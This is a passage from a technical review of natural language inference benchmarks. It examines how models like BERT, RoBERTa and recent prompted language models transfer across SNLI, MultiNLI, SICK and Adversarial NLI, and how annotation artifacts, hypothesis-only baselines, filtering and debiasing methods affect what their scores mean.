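In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) ran the comparison in both directions for six models and added SICK, the older collection of rewritten captions. HBMP is another sentence encoder, and KIM is an attention model that also uses WordNet. The MultiNLI scores are for the matched development set.

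| Model | SNLI, trained on SNLI | SNLI, trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI, trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI, trained on SNLI | SICK, trained on SNLI | SICK, trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 86.1% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| HBMP | 86.6% | 65.3% | 73.2% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 47.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 68.5% | 77.3% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 50.9% |
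| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6% | 69.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 51.4% |
| BERT (base) | 90.4% | 80.4% | 84.0% | 75.5% | 56.9% | 55.0% |

Each drop is relative to the same trained model's score on its training benchmark's test set. The drops range from 3.6 to 33.7 percentage points and average 24.9. BERT had the smallest drop, scoring 84.0% on MultiNLI and 80.4% on SNLI after training on MultiNLI.

A drop of 3.6 points from MultiNLI to SNLI understates the loss, because SNLI is the easier test and accuracy should rise. A better comparison is with the same kind of model trained on the target data. By that measure, BERT loses 10.0 points on SNLI and 8.5 on MultiNLI, and ESIM loses 21.6 and 17.6. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that training on several genres transfers better than training on captions alone, because accuracy dropped less from MultiNLI to SNLI than in the other direction. Comparing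 with models trained on the target data reverses that order for all six models, so most of the difference comes from how hard the two test sets are.

BERT lost less accuracy either way. Its pretraining roughly halved the drop in accuracy when a model trained on one of the two collections was tested on the other. WordNet and ELMo helped much less, so the benefit seems to come from pretraining the whole network rather than from outside knowledge in general.

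### Why SICK defeats every model

Hardly any of the models beat a program that answers "neutral" to every pair, which gets 56.7% on SICK's test set. Training on SNLI and MultiNLI together didn't help much. BERT reached 59.1%, and the others scored between 54.5% and 57.1%. The LSTM from the first SNLI experiments had already scored only 46.7% on SICK in 2015. It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral.

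The errors listed by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis appear to have one cause, which is that SNLI and SICK have different conventions for what counts as a contradiction. In one pair, the premise has a child running outside over fallen leaves, and the hypothesis has a child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. The gold label in SICK is neutral, since there may be two children. BERT answered "contradiction", as SNLI's annotators would have, because the two sentences can't describe the same photograph. BERT also answered "contradiction" when a cowboy in the premise became a cowgirl in the hypothesis.

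Conventions don't explain other errors. BERT predicted "neutral" for the premise that no one was typing and the hypothesis that someone was typing on a keyboard. It also predicted that a blond child going down a slide entails a child with dark hair going down a slide. HBMP predicted that a man who isn't climbing a rocky wall entails a man who is. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis chose their examples at random but listed too few for each model to show how much of the drop comes from conventions and how much from misreading.

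Further training on SICK raised the 2015 LSTM's score to 80.8%, close to the 84% rate at which SICK's own annotators agree. That was more than nine points above the same network trained on SICK alone, so the network had learned something useful from SNLI. A few thousand SICK examples were enough to fix most of what had kept its score low, which could have been the different convention for "contradiction". But SICK's rewriting rules also left clues to the labels, and the network could have learned those from the same examples.

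A low score on outside data can mean that a model misunderstands the sentences or that the new annotators followed a different labelling rule. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model is unlikely to do well by accident on pairs from unfamiliar writers.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues built a test that goes beyond changing the source of the data. They asked people to write pairs that a strong model would get wrong. The collection, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), works as a contest between a writer and a model:

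1. A crowd worker receives a passage of several sentences and a target label, such as contradiction.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label, and the model predicts a label and shows its probabilities.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds.
4. If the model is wrong, two other people label the pair. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie, and the pair is discarded if the group still can't settle on a label.

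The development and test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and that passed this check. The training set also includes pairs that the model got right. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and started again.

| Round | Passages from | Model to beat | Test pairs | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 1,000 | 18.3% of attempts |
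| 2 | Wikipedia | RoBERTa models, also trained on FEVER and round 1 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | RoBERTa models, also trained on round 2 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

FEVER is a collection of factual statements matched with evidence from Wikipedia. In rounds 2 and 3, the system randomly picked one of several models trained with different random seeds for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single network.

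In an example from round 2, melee weapons are for close combat and ranged weapons work from far away, according to the passage. The worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The hypothesis contradicts the passage, but most of its words appear there, and the model answered "entailment".

The first results were poor for models that had almost reached human agreement on the older sets. Guessing gives 33%.

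| Model and training data | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, on SNLI and MultiNLI | 91.3% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, on SNLI and MultiNLI | 92.6% | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, on ANLI only | 83.5% | 86.3% | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| RoBERTa, on all of these and FEVER | 92.6% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| The same, without the premises | 71.4% | 60.2% | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

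BERT scores zero on round 1 because the test set consists of its own errors. Selection lowers the other scores too. Rounds 2 and 3 contain only pairs that fooled some version of RoBERTa, so other versions of RoBERTa do worse than chance on them. The last column of the table of rounds is a fairer measure of how often the models failed. In round 3, the model disagreed with the writer's intended label in 17.5% of attempts, and other people confirmed the writer's label in about half of these cases. So people who were trying to fool the model, and could see its probabilities, failed more than four times in five. The model's error rate was somewhere between 9% and 17%, no more than twice RoBERTa's error rate on MultiNLI. ANLI shows that untrained people can find such errors, but not that the errors are common in ordinary text.

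RoBERTa trained only on ANLI gives the best evidence of transfer in the table. None of its roughly 163,000 training pairs came from SNLI or MultiNLI, and different people wrote them with a different aim. It still reached 86.3% on MultiNLI's matched pairs and 86.5% on the mismatched ones, only about four points below the version trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. A model that relied mainly on the habits of one group of writers would lose much more.

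Nie and colleagues also guarded against learning writers' habits by keeping some workers' pairs out of the training data and putting them only in the test sets. They called the difference in scores on these workers' pairs negligible. Their own numbers suggest otherwise:

| Model and training data | All ANLI test pairs | Pairs by workers unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, on SNLI and MultiNLI | 31.1% | 31.4% |
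| RoBERTa, on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| RoBERTa, on all of these and round 3 | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Models that had never trained on ANLI did equally well on both groups, so the unseen workers' pairs were no harder for them. A gap opened as the models trained on more ANLI data, reaching four points for RoBERTa and five for BERT. This is what one would expect if the models learned something about particular writers. MultiNLI has no comparable test group, but Geva and colleagues found much weaker effects in their experiments on its writers.

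ANLI's hypotheses also contain clues to the labels. RoBERTa scored between 43% and 50% without the premises, well above chance. In rounds 2 and 3, adding the premises raised its accuracy by only two or three points. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that the pairs were too hard for the model to do more than guess from the hypothesis. They ruled out poor training data because a model trained on the same data had scored 86% on MultiNLI.

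Some of the pairs are hard because they require outside knowledge or reasoning about numbers. Nie and colleagues had an expert tag 500 development pairs from each round by the kinds of inference they require. Depending on the round, 53% to 63% required reasoning from outside facts, such as that Rwanda is landlocked. In round 1, 38% depended on numbers, mostly ages and dates. A model that fails on these pairs may understand both sentences but lack a fact or do arithmetic badly. Condoravdi and colleagues raised this problem with their example of deadly nightshade. The expert judged only 3% to 4% of the pairs ambiguous or debatable, so label errors account for little of the difficulty.

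### Current models on Adversarial NLI

Models have improved greatly on ANLI, although the rounds still differ in difficulty. Most recent results come from language models that are given the task as an instruction, without training on the benchmark. Eight years after their first natural language inference comparison, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight such models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, using the ANLI test sets and MultiNLI's matched development set.

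| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |

The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on all their data averaged 56.1% in the same tests. The best score is now 77.9%, more than 20 points higher, from a model that didn't train on the task. The list leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this score probably understates what is possible.

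The two columns rank the models very differently, so MultiNLI accuracy is a poor guide to how a prompted model will do on harder pairs. OLMo 3 7B is within half a point of the top on MultiNLI but last on ANLI. Grok 4.7 is first on ANLI and seventh on MultiNLI, though its scores rest on only 400 items per task, which gives its MultiNLI score a margin of error of more than four points either way. Grok is also the only model in the list that reasons at length before it answers. A model that reasons carefully and has never trained on MultiNLI's labels may apply a stricter standard than the annotators did, and so lose points for answering "neutral" where they accepted a likely inference.

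Round 3 remains the hardest. OLMo 3 32B, scored with a correction for its preference for particular answers, got 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models on round 3 and reported macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. With no examples in the prompt, the larger models (Qwen 3 30B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B) scored 60.0 to 61.5 and the smaller ones 45.5 to 47.0. Adding worked examples raised the scores by 2 to 7 points, and Gemma 3 27B scored highest at 66.8. These gains are probably a little too high, because the paper reports each model's best result from many combinations of example length and number.

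Some of the accuracy of both RoBERTa and the newer models might come from test pairs that appeared in their training text. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write most of the hypotheses. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and only pairs whose labels matched the intended one stayed in the set. The eight models scored between 98.2% and 100% on 168 pairs written in MultiNLI's style, and between 93.2% and 98.0% on 148 pairs written without the best-known clues to the label.

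These scores are far above the same models' scores on MultiNLI. The new set is easier than a random sample of inferences, partly because the filter kept only pairs that people found clear and most pairs had only one volunteer. But the result shows that current models can draw plain inferences in text they have never seen. It also suggests that many of their errors on MultiNLI involve pairs whose labels are disputable or depend on the annotators' conventions.

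### Reducing sentences to lists of facts

*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a sentence a model must preserve to do well on each benchmark by discarding most of it. The system splits each sentence into minimal statements and turns these into triples, each made of two words and one of 28 fixed relations. It adds related triples from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. A small language model then picks the label from the triples alone.

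The triples for the premise "Two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches" include "girl CapableOf play" and "play AtLocation park". ConceptNet supplies "girl IsA child" and "park AtLocation outdoors", and the model predicts "entailment" for the hypothesis "The children are outdoors". Boufouss and colleagues compared this system with the same language model trained on the original sentences.

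| Test set | Original sentences | Triples only | Cost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 | 3% |
| ANLI round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 | 37% |
| ANLI round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 | 46% |
| ANLI round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 | 41% |

The last column shows that the triples lose about two fifths of what the text model achieves above chance in every round, but almost nothing on SNLI. The loss in points shrinks from round 1 to round 3 because the text model is closer to chance on the harder rounds.

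The triples discard features of language that SNLI's captions rarely contain. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same triple. Comparisons such as "taller than" and quantities such as "at least three" have no relation of their own, and the system can't express that someone believes something or that something may happen. A model can do nearly as well on SNLI without representing these features, so a high SNLI score is not evidence that the model represents them. ANLI pairs depend on them much more often, because writers looking for a model's weaknesses target dates, numbers and wording.

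The drop in ANLI scores reflects both this loss and faults in the system itself. The program that splits sentences fell into repetitive loops on 7% of ANLI sentences, and a limit on the number of triples can drop facts from long passages. Adding about 600,000 training pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised the ANLI scores by only 0.6 points on average, so more data would not have closed the gap. The drop on SNLI is small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could account for much of it.

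The system also transferred poorly. Trained only on SNLI's triples, it scored 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8% on the three ANLI rounds, no better than guessing.

### Do outside tests agree with each other?

A researcher who wants to show that a model generalises usually reports a good score on one outside test set. That is sound only if models that do well on one such set also do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using OPT and OLMo2 language models in seven sizes altogether. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested it on seven other sets. They removed all neutral pairs so that disagreements about what counts as neutral couldn't affect the scores. This left a yes-or-no question with a chance score of 50%.

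These are the average scores of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI pairs:

| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | the training source | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | ten genres | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | statements from science exams | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | the older entailment challenges | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | pairs that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
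| ANLI | pairs written to fool a model | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | pronouns that need a referent | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | near-identical wording, often with a changed meaning | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 are two points apart on SNLI, but OPT is 16 points better on SciTail and OLMo2 is 20 points better on PAWS. Which model appears to generalise better therefore depends on the outside test. Without the neutral pairs, OPT still loses 10 points between SNLI and MultiNLI, and OLMo2 loses 14. The models were trained on a few hundred pairs at most, so these results can't establish how large the loss would be after full training.

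Part of any agreement between tests is trivial, since a model that has learned more on its training data usually does better everywhere. Boglioni and colleagues removed this part. They scored each model at many points during a single training run, and for each outside test they fitted a curve that predicts the outside score from the score on the training source at the same moment. The residual is

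*e*ₜ = (outside score at step *t*) − (score predicted from the home score at step *t*),

so it is positive when the model does better on the outside test than its home score would lead one to expect. If two outside tests measured the same general ability, their residuals would rise and fall together, giving a correlation near 1.

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. Two tests could have strongly correlated residuals for one model and negatively correlated residuals for another, and neither larger models nor a different training source made the correlations more consistent. OPT's outside scores also varied widely during training, more than OLMo2's, so a score from a single checkpoint can be misleadingly high or low. They couldn't rule out that the pretraining data included some of the test sets. With so few training pairs and three runs per model, some of the inconsistency is probably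 noise, but a good score on one outside test is weak evidence of how a model will score on another.

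## Tests that hide or scramble part of the input

Hiding or scrambling part of each original pair is a more controlled experiment than using an outside test set, which changes several things at once and so gives results that are hard to interpret. The label describes how two sentences relate, so a reader who sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing. If a program given only the hypothesis does much better than that, its score doesn't measure inference between two sentences, and an ordinary model could get part of its score the same way.

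### Labelling hypotheses without premises

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training fastText, a simple text classifier that uses words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. Their coauthors included Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently did the same with a BiLSTM in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) later used RoBERTa in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

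| Program that reads only the hypothesis | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| BiLSTM | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 72.0% | 60.3% | – |

A program gets some pairs right by luck, so the share of SNLI's hypotheses that give away their labels is probably lower than fastText's 67.0% accuracy. If a program identifies the label for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses among three labels on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. Solving for *k* gives about 0.5 for fastText on SNLI and 0.3 on MultiNLI's matched pairs. These estimates are rough, since most cues make a label more likely without determining it.

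Poliak and colleagues tested their program on ten inference data sets. On six of them, it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The gain was largest on SNLI, at almost 35 points. On SICK, the program labeled every pair neutral, although most of the contradictions there contain negative words. It may have had too few training pairs to learn the pattern, so a failure to beat the baseline doesn't prove that a data set is free of cues.

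Success without the premise doesn't always come from a flaw in the data. In one of the ten sets, the hypotheses state properties of people and things in a described event. The program correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected the same claim about a campaign. Poliak and colleagues regard this as knowledge about the world, which is part of understanding language, though it isn't inference from a premise.

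The check also depends on training, because only a model that has learned from the hypotheses can pick up their writers' habits. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of the language model Gemma 3 scored 21% to 29% without the premise. It concludes from these below-chance scores that simple cues do not give away the answers. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's pairs that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. On a balanced set, a model that always gives the same label averages about 17% over the three classes. If the Gemma models were only given an instruction, not trained on the hypotheses, scores in the twenties may just mean that they gave one answer nearly every time.

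### Where the cues come from

Gururangan and colleagues traced many of the cues to the strategies workers used to write three sentences quickly. SNLI's instructions had illustrated these strategies with sample sentences about two dogs, which used the general words "animals outdoors", added the purpose of catching a stick, and put the pets on a couch.

Workers wrote entailments by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added plausible details such as a purpose, a cause, or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used negation or an activity incompatible with the premise. For example, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote an entailment with "at least three people" on the dock,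 a neutral sentence in which she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and a contradiction in which she is not taking money for them.

Poliak and colleagues counted how often particular words in SNLI's hypotheses come with each label:

| Word | Hypotheses with the word | Commonest label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| instrument | 20 | entailment | 90% |
| tall | 44 | neutral | 93% |
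| because | 23 | neutral | 83% |
| sleeping | 108 | contradiction | 88% |
| cat | 49 | contradiction | 84% |
| Nobody | 52 | contradiction | 100% |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" is probably common in contradictions because many of the photos show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) adds two-word cues such as "is winning" and "waiting for". These usually mark a neutral sentence, because it is rarely clear from a caption who is winning or what someone is waiting for.

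Hypothesis length is another cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailments have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Workers lengthened a sentence when they added a detail and shortened it when they removed one. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, perhaps because its genres vary so much.

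To rank words as cues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if the word had nothing to do with the label:

PMI(word, label) = log [*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label))]

Suppose a collection has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and "sleeping" occurs in 90 contradictions, 5 entailments and 5 neutral hypotheses. Then *p*(sleeping, contradiction) is 90/3,000 = 0.03, *p*(sleeping) is 100/3,000 ≈ 0.033 and *p*(contradiction) is 1/3. The ratio of the first to the product of the other two is 2.7, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is about 0.99. A word that is equally common under all three labels has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. A word that occurs with only one label has the highest possible ratio here, 3, and a PMI of about 1.10.

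Rare words distort this ranking. If "giraffe" occurs only once, in a contradiction, it gets the highest possible PMI. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing the ratios. "Sleeping" then has counts of 190, 105 and 105 and a PMI of about 0.35, while "giraffe" has counts of 101, 100 and 100 and a PMI of about 0.01.

Even the strongest cues occur in few sentences, as the table of SNLI words shows, so fastText must reach its 67% accuracy by combining many small cues. This makes the cues hard to remove, since deleting a short list of words would leave most of them in place.

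The workers' sentences resemble the sample sentences, which suggests that the workers copied the examples, but Gururangan and colleagues didn't test this by giving other workers different examples. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had language models write hypotheses in place of crowd workers, and classifiers that read only these hypotheses could again predict the labels. The word "There" at the start of a sentence was a sign of entailment in the machine-written data but not in SNLI, possibly because the models, too, copied it from examples in their instructions.

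### Easy and hard pairs

To find out how much ordinary models gain from the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the evaluation pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it did not. They then trained three attention models on complete pairs, including the decomposable attention model (DAM) and the later Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), and scored them separately on the easy and hard pairs.

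| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | Matched, easy | Matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The score on all pairs should be the average of the easy and hard scores, weighted by the size of each part. Since fastText labelled 67.0% of SNLI's pairs correctly, the figure for DAM is

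0.670 × 92.4 + 0.330 × 69.4 = 61.9 + 22.9 = 84.8,

which agrees with the reported 84.7 apart from rounding. The same sum comes within about 0.3 points of the reported score for every model in the table.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models rely heavily on the cues and owe most of their success to the easy pairs. The second conclusion holds mostly because easy pairs make up 67% of the test set. They supply 73% of DAM's correct answers, only slightly more than their share. The 23-point gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs is better evidence, but it has several possible causes.

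The hard pairs are the ones fastText got wrong, so the cues in their hypotheses often point to the wrong label. For example, a hard pair might have a premise about a child taking a nap and the entailed hypothesis "A child is sleeping", in which the last word suggests a contradiction. A model that gives some weight to such words will lose accuracy on these pairs even if it also uses the premise. A model that always gave fastText's answer would score 0% on them, and one that guessed would score about 33%. DAM's 69.4% therefore shows that it uses the premise a good deal.

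Hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues, such as doubtful gold labels. A program that learned the usual patterns is more likely to disagree with a doubtful label, so these labels will tend to end up in the hard subset. Some hypotheses may contain cues that fastText can't detect. RoBERTa scores five points higher than fastText without the premises, so the hard subset still contains cues that a stronger model can use.

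Later models do much better on the hard pairs. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, drew 276 easy and 285 hard pairs from SNLI. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for the task scored 98.9% on the easy pairs and 83.1% on the hard ones, and GPT-4o, which received only an instruction, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. With so few hard pairs, the scores on them have a margin of error of about four points. The sampled pairs also seem to have been easier than average for RoBERTa, since its two scores imply about 93.7% accuracy on the whole test set, roughly two points above its usual score.

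GPT-4o was not fine-tuned on SNLI's pairs. Unless it learned the workers' habits from copies of SNLI in its training text, much of its 11-point gap probably comes from pairs that are inherently harder. The cues would then explain only part of RoBERTa's 16-point gap.

### Whether models that read both sentences use the cues

If a model that sees only the hypotheses predicts labels better than chance, the hypotheses contain cues to the labels. A model trained on complete pairs may still have learned to use the premise. One can test this by keeping the hypothesis, changing the premise so that the correct label changes, and checking whether the model's prediction changes too.

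In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, once with hypotheses alone (70% accuracy) and once with both sentences (91%). They then took test pairs that were easy for the hypothesis-only model or for a program that only counts words, and rewrote the premises by hand. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

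They wrote 50 such pairs for each of the six possible changes of label:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy on the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |

On pairs where a new premise changed the label but the hypothesis stayed the same, RoBERTa averaged 73%, while a word-counting program that had both sentences managed 16%. A model that relied on the hypothesis would have kept giving the old label, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. The hypotheses in those pairs still had the added details that usually mark a neutral sentence, which may have outweighed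 the new premise. The average is also 18 points below RoBERTa's ordinary score. Debatable labels may explain some of that loss, since the person who wrote each pair and the person who checked it didn't always agree.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and reached a less favourable conclusion about models trained on MultiNLI. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from an unrelated pair, for example matching the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" with the premise "The dog barked". The correct label is then neutral, so they measured attentiveness as how often the model changed its answer. On the older RTE data, the fine-tuned models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI, twelve fine-tuned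 models did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept a label of entailment or contradiction for two unrelated sentences.

The large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were less attentive than their base versions. BERT's large version changed its answer for 64% of the pairs, compared with 75% for the base version. Strong cues in the data don't always make models inattentive. Every model was at least 97% attentive on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering set in which part of the input nearly gives away the answer.

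Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because random premises didn't reliably produce neutral pairs. Only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked by hand were neutral. Under SNLI's convention, both captions describe the same photo, so a caption about a man at a chalkboard contradicts one about a person with a big bag walking over rough ground. The MultiNLI results may have a similar explanation. A model may read the new premise, assume that it describes the same event as the hypothesis, and call the pair a contradiction. The test doesn't distinguish this mistaken convention from a failure to read the premise.

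To avoid introducing an unrelated event, Ignatev and colleagues replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses, but for only 28.1% of the hard ones. The correct label for almost all of these new pairs is neutral, so the 23-point difference must come from cues in the hypotheses. RoBERTa evidently learned these cues and uses them when the premise is uninformative, but the result doesn't show how much it relies on them when the premise is informative.

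Two models with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in how often they take the premise into account. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with swapped premises, labelled neutral, to T5's training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%. Even near-perfect attentiveness is limited evidence of understanding, since a model that only compares words would easily detect that the two sentences in a swapped pair have nothing in common.

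### Filtering the data and changing the training

Gururangan and colleagues explained why deleting the easy pairs can fail to remove the cues. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, where it becomes a cue against contradiction. Deletion also removes useful examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal. The problem is how unevenly the labels are spread over the words, not errors in individual pairs, so they suggested balancing the cues across labels.

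Le Bras and colleagues dealt with the danger of new cues by searching again after each deletion. Their algorithm, AFLite, works in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on a tenth of the training pairs and use it to turn each of the other pairs into a vector.
2. Split these pairs at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the vectors in one part and let it label the other part.
3. Score each pair by the share of these classifiers that label it correctly.
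4. Delete the pairs with the highest scores and return to step 2, until few predictable pairs remain.

AFLite filtering cut SNLI's 550,000 training pairs to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the development pairs in the same way, and trained models on a random sample of 92,000 pairs to check the effect of training set size.

| | Original SNLI | Random 92,000 training pairs | Filtered SNLI |
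|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Human annotators | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

After filtering, RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI's matched pairs fell from 90.3% to 66.2%. Such drops were taken as a sign that the original scores overstate what models can do. But the filter deletes whatever a classifier can predict from RoBERTa's own vectors, so RoBERTa is bound to do badly on the rest. When the vectors came from ESIM instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9%. The vectors also cover both sentences, so the filter removes pairs that are easy for legitimate reasons along with those that contain cues. The human score fell by ten points, which suggests that many of the remaining pairs are unclear or have doubtful labels. Some cues also remain, since RoBERTa still scores 48.5% from the hypotheses alone.

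Tests on other data are a fairer measure of whether filtering helps. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered set of 182,000 SNLI pairs, about a third of the full data, then trained it further on each round of Adversarial NLI. They compared it with a model first trained on all of SNLI. The filtered data led to higher accuracy in the first round (65.1% against 58.5%) and the third (52.8% against 50.1%), and to almost the same accuracy in the second. The model trained on filtered data also did better on pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. On several other test sets the two models were about equal.

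Other researchers keep all the pairs and change how the model learns from them. In a method called product of experts, they first train a model on hypotheses alone, then multiply its label probabilities by the main model's while the main model trains. When the hypothesis-only model is already confident and correct, the main model has little left to learn, so it learns mostly from the other pairs. Only the main model is used at test time.

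Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried a simpler variant on SNLI that gives less weight to pairs on which the hypothesis-only model is confident. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The drop in agreement is weak evidence because it is unclear how much of the original agreement was excessive. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right, and Mathew gives two figures for that model's accuracy, 45.8% and 57.7%.

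Results on the hard pairs are easier to interpret. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that removing some of the cue-heavy training pairs and penalising sentence vectors that reveal the label each only partly closed the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs. Adjusting the weight of each pair during training closed much more of it. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), training on machine-written pairs with weaker links between words and labels raised accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs by about 2.5 points over training on SNLI itself. BERT's gain on MultiNLI's hard pairs was larger.

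A model that scores higher on hard pairs may still encode the cues. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that this kind of training made the cues easier to extract from models' internal vectors. The final layer had apparently learned to give less weight to information that the rest of the network still carried.

### Shuffling the words

Another test keeps every word but scrambles the order. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained several models on MultiNLI and tested them on 100 randomly shuffled versions of each sentence pair, with no word in its original place. In one pair, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and RoBERTa still answered "entailment".

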